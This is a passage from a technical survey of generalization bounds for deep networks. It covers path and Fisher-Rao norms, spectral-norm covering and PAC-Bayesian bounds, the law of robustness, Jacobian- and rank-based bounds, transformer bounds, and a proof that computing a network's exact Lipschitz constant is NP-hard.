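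$$\frac{4B\,\phi_1}{\sqrt n}\sqrt{L\log3+\log(3\,d\,d_{\text{out}})},$$

where $d_{\text{out}}$ is the number of outputs and $\phi_1$ is the largest path norm allowed. With ten layers, 3,072 inputs, ten outputs, 50,000 examples and $B=1$, this is about $0.085\,\phi_1$, so the path norm would have to be below 12 for the bound to be less than 1. The path norms of standard trained image classifiers are larger by many orders of magnitude. The framework doesn't cover attention, the main component of language models.

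### The Fisher-Rao norm

The path norm is the same for all rescalings of a network, but two networks can compute the same function without being rescalings of each other. The network $\sigma(x)-\sigma(x)$ is zero everywhere and has path norm 2. Liang, Poggio and colleagues (2017), in *Fisher-Rao Metric, Geometry, and Complexity of Neural Networks*, propose a measure without this problem. Collect all the weights in one vector $\theta$ and let $\ell$ be the loss. The Fisher-Rao norm is

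$$\|\theta\|_{\text{fr}}=\sqrt{\mathbb E\,\big\langle\nabla_\theta\,\ell(f(x),y),\,\theta\big\rangle^2}.$$

It looks as if it depends on every weight, but for ReLU networks without biases most of that dependence cancels. Multiplying all the weights by $t$ multiplies the output by $t^L$. Differentiating at $t=1$ gives $\langle\nabla_\theta f,\theta\rangle=Lf$, and the chain rule then turns the definition into

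$$\|\theta\|_{\text{fr}}=L\,\sqrt{\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial f}\,f(x)\Big)^2\Big]}.$$

The Fisher-Rao norm then depends only on the function, the loss and the data. For the absolute loss $|f(x)-y|$ the derivative is $\pm1$, so the norm is $L$ times the root mean square of the output. It isn't a true norm because it violates the triangle inequality.

Liang and colleagues show that the Fisher-Rao norm divided by $L$ is never larger than the spectral, group or path norm, once each of these is multiplied by a suitable factor for the size of the data. They present this as a unifying property, but it is a weakness for controlling capacity, because the same limit on a smaller measure admits more functions. With the absolute loss and an average over the training sample, the Fisher-Rao norm of a network of given depth depends only on the root mean square of its outputs. This is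 1 for any network that outputs $\pm1$ on every training example, whatever the labels, so a limit on the norm can't exclude networks that fit random labels this way while admitting those that fit true labels.

For deep linear networks with Fisher-Rao norm $\|\theta\|_{\text{fr}}\le Lr$, Liang and colleagues prove that the complexity is at most $r\sqrt{d/n}$, with no dependence on width or depth, but such a network is only a linear function of its $d$ inputs. Their bound for ReLU networks has an extra term, the largest distance from any function in the Fisher-Rao class to the nearest one with a small spectral, group or path norm. They don't bound that term, and it can't be small for networks large enough to fit random labels. The Fisher-Rao norm therefore isn't a capacity measure in the way the path norm is, though it may still be useful as a statistic to compare with the generalization gap.

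### Norm-constrained and sparse networks in 2025 and 2026

*Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis, 2025) studies networks whose product of largest row 1-norms is at most $M$. For ReLU networks without biases, it gives a lower bound to compare with the upper bound of Golowich and colleagues. The lower bound is $Ms/(2\sqrt{2n})$, where $s$ is the root mean square of the largest input coordinate. It holds because the class contains the linear functions $Mx_j/2$, which two ReLU units can compute. At ten layers and 3,072 inputs, the two bounds differ by a factor of about 17 if $s$ is as large as the inputs allow, so the upper bound's dependence on depth and width cannot be improved much for this norm.

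They mainly study how such a limit restricts what networks can approximate. A class of low capacity can't approximate every smooth function well, because it would then have the higher capacity of the smooth functions. They extend the resulting limits from ReLU to general activation functions. Maiale and colleagues call the product of weight norms the Lipschitz constant of the network and suggest estimating $M$ by computing that constant. This is a mistake because the product is only an upper bound on the constant, so the estimate could be far too low. For example, the absolute value, written with ReLU as $\sigma(x)+\sigma(-x)$, has a product of 2 but a Lipschitz constant of 1.

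Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, return to counting weights, but count only those that are not zero. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound on the gap is

$$\sqrt{\frac Ln\sum_{k=1}^L\|W_k\|_0},$$

where $\|W_k\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries. Take ten layers of a million weights each, with 1% of them nonzero and ten connections into every unit. Replacing all ten million weights with the 100,000 nonzero ones makes the bound ten times smaller. It still needs more than a million examples to fall below 1. An earlier bound for sparse networks by Galanti and colleagues, which comes from peeling off layers, contains the number of connections per unit to the power $L$, here $10^{10}$.

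Trained weights are rarely exactly zero, so Nong and Ledent also treat networks with a few large weights and many small ones. They split each matrix accordingly, counting the large entries and using norms for the small ones. They measure sparsity by the sum of $|W_{ij}|^p$, with $p$ between 0 and 1. When $p$ is the same for all layers, the main term contains the product of the spectral norms only to the power $p/(p+2)$. A product of 1,024 thus contributes a factor of about 10 at $p=1$, 4 at $p=1/2$, and 1 in the limit $p\to0$. The layer widths reappear in the bound, also to a small power.

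This does not necessarily contradict the lower bounds that make a product of norms look unavoidable. Nong and Ledent argue that those bounds mostly concern the size of the output. One of them uses a network of width 1 with a one-dimensional input, which can output very large numbers but can produce very few different labellings. The linear functions in the lower bound of Maiale and colleagues are a similar case. With a bounded loss, or spectral norms near 1, the known lower bounds do not rule out a much weaker dependence on the product.

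## Generalization bounds that use the product of spectral norms

To keep capacity from growing with width, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, multiply the product of spectral norms by a correction factor and call the result the spectral complexity:

$$R=\Big(\prod_{k=1}^L\|W_k\|_2\Big)\Big(\sum_{k=1}^L\Big(\frac{\|W_k-M_k\|_{2,1}}{\|W_k\|_2}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

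The $(2,1)$ norm, which is the group norm with $p=2$ and $q=1$, sums the Euclidean lengths of the units' incoming weight vectors. The $M_k$ are reference matrices, which one must choose before seeing the data. The natural choice is zero for a plain network and the identity matrix for a residual network, where each layer adds an adjustment to its input. With the identity as the reference, the correction factor grows only as the layers move away from the identity.

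With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network and every margin $\gamma>0$ satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{wrong class}]\le\hat e_\gamma+\tilde O\Big(\frac{\|X\|_F\,R}{\gamma\,n}\ln h+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}\Big).$$

Here $\hat e_\gamma$ is the fraction of training examples with margin at most $\gamma$, $\|X\|_F$ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and further logarithms. The $h$ in the logarithm is the larger of the input dimension and the largest layer width. If every input has length at most $B$, the main term is of order $BR/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. A larger $\gamma$ shrinks this term but counts more training examples as errors. The bound holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation functions that are zero at zero. It does not depend explicitly on the number of classes.

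In the earlier example with three hidden units, the weight vectors have lengths 3, 2 and $\sqrt5$, so the first matrix has a $(2,1)$ norm of 7.24 and a ratio of $7.24/3.67\approx1.97$. The last layer has a ratio of 1. The correction factor is therefore about 4.13, which raises the product bound of 6.36 to a spectral complexity of 26.2.

The improvement over Frobenius norms shows up in deeper networks. In the earlier example of ten layers of width 100 with every singular value equal to 2, each $(2,1)$ norm is 200, each ratio is 100, and the correction factor is $10^{3/2}\cdot100\approx3{,}162$. Multiplying this by the product of spectral norms, 1,024, gives $R\approx3.2$ million, whereas the product of Frobenius norms was about $10^{13}$. For unit-length inputs and a margin of 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, the main term falls below 1 at about $10^{13}$ examples instead of $10^{26}$,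 which is still far too many to be practical.

### How an error grows through the layers

The proof replaces the infinite class of networks with a finite list of functions. A cover at scale $\varepsilon$ is a list such that every network in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of some function on it, measured by the Euclidean distance between their outputs on the whole sample. The covering number is the length of the shortest such list.

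Start with a single layer. Let $Z_{k-1}$ hold the outputs of layer $k-1$, one column per training example, so that $Z_0$ holds the inputs. If $\|W_k-M_k\|_{2,1}\le b_k$, the possible values of $W_kZ_{k-1}$ have a cover at scale $\varepsilon_k$ whose size $N_k$ satisfies

$$\ln N_k\le\Big\lceil\frac{b_k^2\,\|Z_{k-1}\|_F^2}{\varepsilon_k^2}\Big\rceil\ln(2h^2).$$

The reference matrix is the same for every network, so the cover only has to handle the difference $W_k-M_k$. The contribution of this difference can be written as a weighted average of contributions from single matrix entries, and Maurey's lemma approximates it by the average of $m$ of these drawn at random. The expected squared error is at most $b_k^2\|Z_{k-1}\|_F^2/m$, so some sequence of $m$ draws has an average at least that accurate. Setting $m$ to the bracketed number above reduces the error to $\varepsilon_k$, and there are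 at most $(2h^2)^m$ such sequences, which bounds the size of the cover. The same argument with a Frobenius norm in place of the $(2,1)$ norm would put an extra factor of $h$ into the bracket.

The next step is to stack the layers. Suppose the cover already contains an approximation $\hat Z_{k-1}$ to the previous layer's output, and let $\hat W_k$ be the listed matrix for layer $k$. Since the activation function is 1-Lipschitz,

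$$\|Z_k-\hat Z_k\|_F\le\|W_k(Z_{k-1}-\hat Z_{k-1})\|_F+\|(W_k-\hat W_k)\hat Z_{k-1}\|_F\le\|W_k\|_2\,\|Z_{k-1}-\hat Z_{k-1}\|_F+\varepsilon_k.$$

This is where the product comes from. Layer $k$ multiplies the error it inherits by $\|W_k\|_2$ and adds its own error $\varepsilon_k$, so at the output the total error is at most

$$\sum_{k=1}^L\varepsilon_k\,\|W_{k+1}\|_2\cdots\|W_L\|_2.$$

With ten layers of spectral norm 2, an error of 0.01 in the first layer can grow to 5.12 by the last. The product bound on the Lipschitz constant is loose because it assumes this same worst case.

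The norms of the earlier layers enter through $\|Z_{k-1}\|_F$, which can be as large as $\|X\|_F\|W_1\|_2\cdots\|W_{k-1}\|_2$. Each layer's term thus contains the product of the norms of all the other layers, which is the full product divided by $\|W_k\|_2$. The exponents $2/3$ and $3/2$ come from choosing the $\varepsilon_k$ to make the list as short as possible for a given total error.

Finally, a standard integral over all scales converts the covering number into a bound on the Rademacher complexity. This complexity uses a loss that is 1 for negative margins and falls linearly to 0 at margin $\gamma$. The slope of the loss has magnitude $1/\gamma$, which is why the bound divides by the margin.

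A better proof can't remove the product of spectral norms from the bound if the only information is a limit $r$ on that product. Bartlett and colleagues show that the complexity is then at least a constant times $r\|X\|_F/n$, because the class contains linear functions with a weight vector of length $r$. (The printed formula omits the division by $n$.) This lower bound doesn't contain the upper bound's correction factor, so some gap remains between the two.

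### Adding noise to the weights

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, reach a similar bound by a shorter route. PAC-Bayesian theory bounds the error of a randomly perturbed predictor. One fixes a distribution over weights in advance, the prior, and after training adds random noise to the trained weights $w$. The expected gap of the noisy network is then at most of order $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/n}$, where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution of the noisy weights is from the prior. If the prior and the noise are both Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation $s$ in every weight, the divergence is

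$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac1{2s^2}\sum_{k=1}^L\|W_k\|_F^2.$$

So more noise gives a better bound, as long as the noisy network still behaves like the original one. The margin $\gamma$ determines how much noise is allowed. If the noise changes every score by less than $\gamma/4$, it changes the difference between two scores by less than $\gamma/2$. Training examples with a margin above $\gamma$ then keep a margin above $\gamma/2$, and the original network correctly classifies any new example that the noisy network classifies with a margin above $\gamma/2$. The noise only needs to keep the score changes below $\gamma/4$ with probability one half.

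What remains is a limit on how far noise in the weights can move the output. Let $U_k$ be the noise in layer $k$, with $\|U_k\|_2\le\|W_k\|_2/L$. For inputs of length at most $B$, the output changes by at most

$$e\,B\Big(\prod_{k=1}^L\|W_k\|_2\Big)\sum_{k=1}^L\frac{\|U_k\|_2}{\|W_k\|_2}.$$

The proof is again by induction on the layers. Here each layer multiplies the change from the previous layer by at most $\|W_k\|_2+\|U_k\|_2\le(1+1/L)\|W_k\|_2$. Over $L$ layers, the factors of $1+1/L$ multiply to at most $e$.

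A random matrix of width $h$ with entries of size $s$ has a spectral norm of order $s\sqrt h$, up to a logarithm. After rescaling the layers to equal spectral norms, one can therefore solve for the largest permissible $s$ and insert it into the divergence. The result is

$$\Pr[\text{wrong class}]\le\hat e_\gamma+O\left(\sqrt{\frac{B^2L^2h\ln(Lh)\,\prod_k\|W_k\|_2^2\,\sum_k\|W_k\|_F^2/\|W_k\|_2^2+\ln(Ln/\delta)}{\gamma^2n}}\right).$$

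The prior cannot depend on the trained weights, but the best $s$ does, so the proof covers the relevant values of the average spectral norm with a grid and proves the bound for every grid point at once. The constant hidden in the $O$ is more than 100.

### The two bounds term by term

| Part of the bound | Bartlett and colleagues | Neyshabur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Growth through the layers | $\prod_k\lVert W_k\rVert_2$ | $\prod_k\lVert W_k\rVert_2$ |
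| Second measure of the weights | $(2,1)$ norm over spectral norm | Frobenius norm over spectral norm |
| How the layers combine | sum of $2/3$ powers, raised to $3/2$ | $L$ times the root of a sum of squares |
| Explicit width | only in a logarithm | $\sqrt h$ |
| Inputs, margin and sample size | $\lVert X\rVert_F/(\gamma n)$ | $B/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ |
| Activation function | any 1-Lipschitz function with value 0 at 0 | ReLU |

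Up to constants and logarithms, the covering bound is never larger than the PAC-Bayesian bound. This follows from two inequalities. The $(2,1)$ norm of a matrix is at most $\sqrt h$ times its Frobenius norm, and the sum of $2/3$ powers raised to $3/2$ is at most $L$ times the root of the sum of squares. The two bounds agree when all units and all layers have equal norms. In the ten-layer example, the PAC-Bayesian correction factor is $\sqrt{10^2\cdot100\cdot1{,}000}\approx3{,}162$, the same as before. If only one unit per layer had nonzero incoming weights, the covering factor would be 31.6 and the PAC-Bayesian factor 316.

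This ranking was less clear when the PAC-Bayesian bound first appeared, because the preprint of Bartlett and colleagues used the sum of all absolute weights. For dense matrices, that sum can be $\sqrt h$ times the $(2,1)$ norm, and the PAC-Bayesian bound was smaller on such matrices. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that the revised covering bound is always at least as good as theirs.

Neither bound easily improves on counting weights, which gives a gap of order $\sqrt{L^2h^2/n}$ up to logarithms. Even in the most favourable case, where $B/\gamma$ times the product is about 1, the PAC-Bayesian bound is smaller than this only if $\|W_k\|_F$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{h/L}\,\|W_k\|_2$. Lowering every singular value in the example from 2 to 1 reduces the product to 1, but the term under the root is still $10^7/n$, compared with $10^6/n$ for counting. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that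 norm-based bounds can improve on counting only when the weight matrices have special structure, such as low rank or many similar units. They also acknowledge that a PAC-Bayesian bound which Dziugaite and Roy evaluated numerically is much tighter than either formula.

One source of slack is that the noise has the same size in every weight, so the most sensitive weights limit the noise in all the others. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, let the noise differ between weights and be correlated. A sensitivity matrix describes how the output responds to noise in each direction, and the noise covariance that minimizes the divergence then has a closed form. Different bounds follow if the sensitivity matrix is diagonal, low-rank or circulant (the structure of a convolution), and some earlier results are special cases.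 The approach also avoids having to bound the spectral norm of a random matrix. However, it mainly refines the factor that comes from the noise and the structure of the layers. The bounds still depend on a spectral complexity, so the worst-case growth from layer to layer remains.

### What the true Lipschitz constant would give

The product of spectral norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant $K$, often a loose one, but $K$ cannot replace it in the covering proof. The proof requires a bound on how much an error in a hidden layer can change the output, and $K$ only limits the effect of changes to the input. For example, $\sigma(x)-\sigma(x)$ has $K=0$, but an error in only one of its two hidden units changes the output by the full size of that error.

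Could a different proof use $K$ alone? Von Luxburg and Bousquet (2004), in *Distance-Based Classification with Lipschitz Functions*, developed the theory of classifiers that are limited only by their Lipschitz constant, and treated $1/K$ as the margin. The difficulty is the size of this class. Take all $K$-Lipschitz functions on the $d$-dimensional unit cube with values between −1 and 1, and divide the cube into cells of side $\varepsilon/K$. For a fixed dimension, the function changes by no more than a constant times $\varepsilon$ within a cell, so one rounded value per cell describes it to that accuracy. Conversely, each cell has room for a small bump of height proportional to $\varepsilon$, pointing up or down independently of the others. There are about $(K/\varepsilon)^d$ cells, and the covering number is therefore exponential in this number:

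$$\ln N(\varepsilon)\approx(K/\varepsilon)^d.$$

The integral that turned covering numbers into Rademacher complexity now gives, for $d>2$ and up to constants,

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}\lesssim\min_{\alpha>0}\Big(\alpha+\frac1{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^1\Big(\frac K\varepsilon\Big)^{d/2}d\varepsilon\Big)\approx K\,n^{-1/d}.$$

The two terms balance at $\alpha=Kn^{-1/d}$. With $K=1$, reaching a complexity of 0.1 takes about $10^d$ examples, or ten billion in ten dimensions. Gonon and colleagues contrasted this slow rate with their path-norm bound.

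A sharper analysis of the same class would not help. The cube contains at least $(K/2)^d$ points that are at least $2/K$ apart, and the class can fit any labels on such points, as noted earlier. Hong, Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces*, extend this result to other spaces and function classes using the fat-shattering dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way with a given margin. At scale $\varepsilon$, this dimension is of order $(K/\varepsilon)^d$ for any class of $K$-Lipschitz functions, including a class of networks, that is just rich enough to approximate all such functions to accuracy $\varepsilon$. Here $d$ is the dimension of the space on which the data lie, so inputs near a low-dimensional surface are less of a problem than their number of coordinates suggests.

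Knowing the exact Lipschitz constant would therefore not be enough to give a dimension-free bound. The product of spectral norms gives one only when the function is also known to be a network with a limited correction factor.

### The law of robustness

Combining $K$ with the number of weights removes the exponential dependence on dimension, but requires an assumption about the inputs. This follows from a theorem proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021). The paper uses the theorem for a different purpose, to show that a network that fits noisy data must have a large Lipschitz constant unless it has very many weights.

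The assumption is isoperimetry. For every bounded $K$-Lipschitz function $f$ and every $t\ge0$, the inputs must satisfy

$$\Pr\big(|f(x)-\mathbb E f(x)|\ge t\big)\le2\exp\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cK^2}\Big)$$

with a constant $c$. High-dimensional Gaussian inputs of typical length 1 have this property, as do mixtures of a moderate number of such distributions. With $d=3{,}072$ and $c=K=1$, the function differs from its mean by 0.1 or more with a probability of less than one in a million.

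Now give the examples random labels 0 and 1. A single $K$-Lipschitz function cannot take both values often: one of the two has probability at most about $\exp(-d/K^2)$. Roughly half the examples carry that label, so the function fits all $n$ labels with probability of order $\exp(-nd/K^2)$, up to constants in the exponent. A network with $P$ weights of limited size can realize about $\exp(P)$ distinguishable functions, up to logarithms in the exponent. For one of them to fit the labels, $P$ must be at least about $nd/K^2$. The general theorem replaces random labels with any labels that contain noise. If the mean squared training error is below the noise level by $\varepsilon$, then, up to logarithms and constants,

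$$K\gtrsim\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}}.$$

Fitting $n$ labels can take as few as about $n$ weights, but a fit with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 takes about $nd$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is about 154 million. The small Inception network of the random-label experiment has $p = 1.65$ million weights, so $\sqrt{nd/p}$, the scale of the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant, is about 9.7. This is only a rough indication, since nobody has shown that photographs satisfy isoperimetry with $d$ equal to the number of pixel values, and a lower effective dimension would weaken the bound.

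Rearranging the law gives a capacity bound that contains the true Lipschitz constant. A network with $P$ weights and constant $K$ can't fit noise on many more than $K^2P/d$ examples. This bound is the number of weights multiplied by $K^2/d$, so it is lower than the weight count when $K^2 < d$. The law implies that a network with too few weights can't fit the noise with a small $K$, but not that training will find such a fit when there are enough weights.

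Later work tests each assumption. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law from regression to classification and explains why isoperimetry matters. Any bounded function obeys a standard concentration inequality, and isoperimetry improves on it only while $K<\sqrt{d/c}$, or about 55 for 3,072 dimensions and $c=1$. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) drop the isoperimetry assumption in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*. *Does Order Matter* (2026) summarizes their result as a lower bound on $K$ that can be of order $n^{1/d}$ for general bounded distributions. This matches the rate given above for Lipschitz functions, but at CIFAR-10's size it equals 1.004, so it rules out almost nothing.

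Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness also restricts the size of the weights, letting each grow only polynomially in $n$ and $d$. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes this restriction for two-layer networks, but three-layer networks with unlimited weights can violate the law.

### Jacobians measured on the training data

The lower bounds on capacity that contain the product assume nothing about how a network behaves on its training inputs. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, use this gap. They replace the product with the largest spectral norm $J$ of the Jacobian between any two layers, evaluated only at the training inputs. They also measure the largest length $T$ of any hidden-layer output or input there. When $J$ and $T$ are at least 1, the simplified bound on the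 test error is, up to logarithms,

$$\frac{\big(\frac J\gamma+L^3J^2\big)\,T\,\big(1+\sum_k\|W_k\|_{2,1}^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}+L^2J\,\big(1+\sum_k\|W_k\|_{1,1}^{2/3}\big)^{3/2}}{\sqrt n}+L\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n}.$$

The network must classify every training example correctly with margin at least $\gamma$, and its activation function must have a Lipschitz derivative, which excludes the ReLU.

Such a bound is hard to prove because standard capacity arguments require a class of networks fixed before the sample is drawn, and the class of networks with small Jacobians on the sample depends on the sample. Wei and Ma change the loss instead of the class. Their modified loss equals the original one wherever the hidden outputs and Jacobians stay below chosen limits, and it rises smoothly to 1 once any of them exceeds its limit. The modified loss is never below the original, and the two agree on the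 training data, so a bound on the generalization gap of the modified loss also bounds the network's test error.

The covering argument requires the modified loss to be Lipschitz in every hidden layer, whatever the input. Wei and Ma therefore limit the Jacobian between every pair of layers. Checking only the derivative of the output with respect to each layer isn't enough, because that derivative itself depends on the later layers in a complicated way. They expand each Jacobian by the chain rule and change one factor at a time, which keeps the error polynomial in the chosen limits rather than exponential in depth. This step requires a smooth activation function, because the derivative of the ReLU jumps at zero, so a tiny change in a hidden unit can change the Jacobian abruptly. For ReLU networks, Wei and Ma sketch a variant that also depends on how close the units' inputs come to zero, as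 does an earlier bound by Nagarajan and Kolter. These bounds become large in trained networks because some inputs are very close to zero.

A quantity that grows polynomially with depth can still be large. If the Jacobians stay at $J=2$ and the margin is 1, the first bracket is 4,002 at ten layers, which is more than 1,024, the product of ten spectral norms of 2. At thirty layers the bracket is about 108,000, while the product is about a billion. The full theorem is tighter because it treats the Jacobians of different layers separately.

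Wei and Ma also penalized Jacobians during training. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the test error of a 16-layer residual network from 10.44% to 8.25% without data augmentation, and from 5.98% to 5.46% with a low learning rate. They report no run with the penalty in the standard setting, where the error without the penalty was 4.43%, so the experiment shows a benefit only in settings where generalization was already worse.

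Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, also replaces a global measure with a local one. The paper's generalization bound uses local Lipschitz constants and covers networks that have no finite global constant. Than combines the bound with an analysis of normalization layers, which subtract the mean of their inputs and divide by the standard deviation $s$. Layer normalization does this across the units, separately for each input. It stretches small changes by at most $1/\sqrt{s^2+\epsilon_0}$, where $\epsilon_0$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $s=10$ at three such layers, together they can shrink a small change about a thousandfold. Than calls this effect exponential capacity control in the paper's subtitle.

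The effect depends entirely on the variance being large. At $s=0.1$, the same layer can stretch a change tenfold. The analysis also leaves out the trainable scale that usually follows the division and can undo it. For batch normalization, which treats each unit separately, Than gives the Lipschitz constant as the Euclidean length of the vector of values $1/\sqrt{s_j^2+\epsilon_0}$. In Euclidean distance the constant is the largest of these values, so the formula can be too large by a factor of $\sqrt h$. A division that shrinks the Lipschitz constant may also shrink the margin, so their ratio may not improve.

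### Counting the directions that features use

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, replace the product with the number of directions in which a network's hidden outputs vary. For layers of width $h_k$, with $h_0=d$, their bound on the gap has the form

$$\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^L(h_k+h_{k-1})\,r_k},$$

where $r_k$ is the effective dimension of the inputs to layer $k$, a smoothed version of their rank. If these inputs fill only a few directions, most of the weights in $W_k$ have no effect on the sample. Consider ten layers of width 100 and 50,000 examples. When the features use all 100 directions, the expression equals 2. With five directions it falls to 0.45, whatever the spectral norms are. The formula leaves out constants, as well as factors that are logarithmic only if the features have low rank or a rapidly decaying spectrum.

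The proof builds on the PAC-Bayesian idea. It fixes a prior over networks and asks how much of the prior lies within a small distance $\varepsilon$ of the trained network, where distance means the difference in loss. If that share is $\pi_\varepsilon$, the gap is at most of order

$$\varepsilon+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi_\varepsilon)}n},$$

plus a small term for the confidence level, and one may choose the best $\varepsilon$ for each network. A network with many near-equivalents therefore has a low complexity of its own, even if its class also contains networks that memorize. Li and Xu then show how the directions used by each layer determine $\pi_\varepsilon$.

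The version of the bound that holds without further conditions cannot be computed from the training sample alone, because it measures the features on that sample and on the unknown distribution of new inputs together. To use only the training sample, Li and Xu need the directions that matter on the sample to match those that matter on new data, down to a certain resolution. They leave open whether natural conditions on the features guarantee this match. Until someone proves that they do, a value computed from training features is only an estimate of the bound.

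### Transformers

The bounds so far apply to networks that alternate between multiplying by a matrix and applying a fixed function. A transformer, the architecture of language models, works on a sequence of tokens, each represented by a vector of dimension $h$. In each layer, an attention step replaces every token's vector with a weighted average of transformed token vectors, using weights that depend on the tokens. The layer then multiplies each result by another matrix.

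Edelman and colleagues (2022) and Trauger and Tewari (2024) extend the covering argument to transformers. In *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers*, Sakai and Imaizumi (2026) summarize the leading factor in both bounds as a matrix norm times $C^LL^{3/2}$. $C$ is the largest factor by which an error can grow in one layer, and $C^L$ takes the place of the product of spectral norms. Edelman and colleagues use the $(2,1)$ norm, and their bound depends only logarithmically on the sequence length. Trauger and Tewari remove this dependence by using the sum of absolute weights.

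Sakai and Imaizumi weaken the factor $C^L$ by using the singular values of each matrix. For an index $p$ between 0 and 2, let $S_p$ be the sum of the $p$-th powers of the singular values, which is the rank at $p=0$ and the squared Frobenius norm at $p=2$. If all matrices share the same $S_p$, the gap is of order $1/\sqrt n$ times

$$S_p^{\frac1{p+2}}\;C^{\frac{Lp}{p+2}}\;L^{\frac{2p+2}{p+2}}\;h^{\frac{p+1}{p+2}}.$$

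With $C=2$ and 12 layers, $C^L$ is 4,096, while the corresponding factor here is 64 at $p=2$, 16 at $p=1$ and 1 at $p=0$. The exponent $p/(p+2)$ also appears in Nong and Ledent's bound for sparse networks, for a similar reason. The proof splits each matrix's singular values at a threshold, treats the part with the few large ones as a low-rank matrix, and uses a norm only for the rest. A low-rank matrix has few free parameters, and using a finer grid for these parameters increases the log of the covering number only logarithmically, so later layers can magnify the approximation errors without loosening the bound much.

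The bound holds for all choices of $p$ at once, so one can choose $p$ after training, separately for each matrix. This suits transformers, because the singular values of their attention matrices often decay faster than those of their other matrices. The theorem assumes a single attention head per layer, spectral norms below fixed limits, and a normalization that keeps every token vector at length 1 or less. It also assumes no skip connections, which practical transformers rely on.

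The bound's better dependence on depth is partly offset by a worse dependence on width, since $h$ now appears as a power. Take 12 layers and $h=768$. At $p=0$ and full rank, the factor is $\sqrt{768}\cdot12\cdot\sqrt{768}=9{,}216$, so even without constants and logarithms, the bound falls below 1 only beyond 85 million training sequences. That threshold drops to 5.5 million if every matrix has rank 50. Sakai and Imaizumi compared the leading factors on a family of small pretrained BERT language models, and theirs grew much more slowly with depth and width than that of Edelman and colleagues. The comparison doesn't show whether either bound is below 1 for any of these models.

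## Proof that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard

The generalization bounds above don't require the exact Lipschitz constant $K$. But the exact value is useful for guaranteeing that a small change to an image can't change its classification, because any overestimate weakens the guarantee. Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing $K$ exactly is NP-hard, even for two-layer networks.

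The theorem concerns the problem of deciding whether the Lipschitz constant $K$ of a two-layer ReLU network without biases is at most $\tau$, given its weight matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ and a number $\tau\ge0$. An algorithm that computes $K$ also solves this problem. Conversely, if the network has one output and integer weights, every gradient has integer entries, so $K^2$ is an integer and we can find it by binary search, solving the decision problem at each step.

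The proof reduces a known NP-hard problem to computing the Lipschitz constant $K$ by translating each instance, in polynomial time, into a network whose $K$ gives the answer. A polynomial-time algorithm for computing $K$ would therefore solve the original problem in polynomial time.

### From a quadratic function to a network

The original problem is to maximize a convex quadratic function over a hypercube,

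$$\max_{u\in[0,1]^h}u^\top Hu,$$

where $H$ is a positive definite matrix. Minimizing such a function is easy, because any local minimum is also the global one. Maximizing it is NP-hard, and many corners of the cube can be local maxima.

Scaman and Virmaux write $H$ as $W_1W_1^\top$, use $W_1$ as the first weight matrix and set every output weight to 1. If $w_j$ is row $j$ of $W_1$, the network is

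$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^h\sigma(w_j\cdot x).$$

Let $u_j$ be 1 if unit $j$ is active and 0 if it isn't. The gradient is the sum of the active units' weight vectors, $W_1^\top u$, and its squared length is $u^\top W_1W_1^\top u=u^\top Hu$. The value of the quadratic function at a corner $u$ of the cube is therefore the squared length of the network's gradient when the active units are those with $u_j=1$.

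This quantity is the square of the Jacobian's spectral norm, although the appendix containing the proof calls it the spectral norm. If the active weight vectors add up to $(3,4)$, the formula gives 25, while the slope is 5. The error doesn't affect the proof, because the next step maximizes the squared norm. A threshold of 25 for the quadratic function becomes $\tau=5$ for the network.

In the earlier example with three hidden units, two of the eight activation patterns were impossible. Here all $2^h$ patterns occur because $H$ has full rank. This makes the $h$ weight vectors linearly independent, so $W_1x$ can equal any vector in $\mathbb R^h$. For instance, solving $W_1x=(1,-1,1)$ gives an $x$ that activates only the first and third of three units. Linear independence requires at least as many inputs as hidden units.

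The quadratic problem also allows fractional values of $u_j$, whereas the slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1. With the other coordinates fixed, the objective is a parabola in $u_j$ with leading coefficient $\|w_j\|^2>0$. It opens upwards, so its maximum on $[0,1]$ is at 0 or 1. Moving each coordinate in turn to its better endpoint never lowers the value, so the quadratic function reaches its maximum at a corner. Hence $K^2$ equals that maximum.

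The original problem was known to be hard long before the question about networks arose. *Computational complexity of norm-maximization* (Bodlaender, Gritzmann and colleagues, 1990) proved that it is NP-hard to find the longest vector in a parallelotope (a parallelogram in any number of dimensions) with a corner at the origin. Such a set consists of all sums $\sum_ju_jw_j$ with $0\le u_j\le1$ and linearly independent $w_j$, so finding its longest vector is the Lipschitz problem restated. Starting from this version also avoids the irrational square roots that factoring a given $H$ can introduce into the weights.

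### The longest vector in a zonotope

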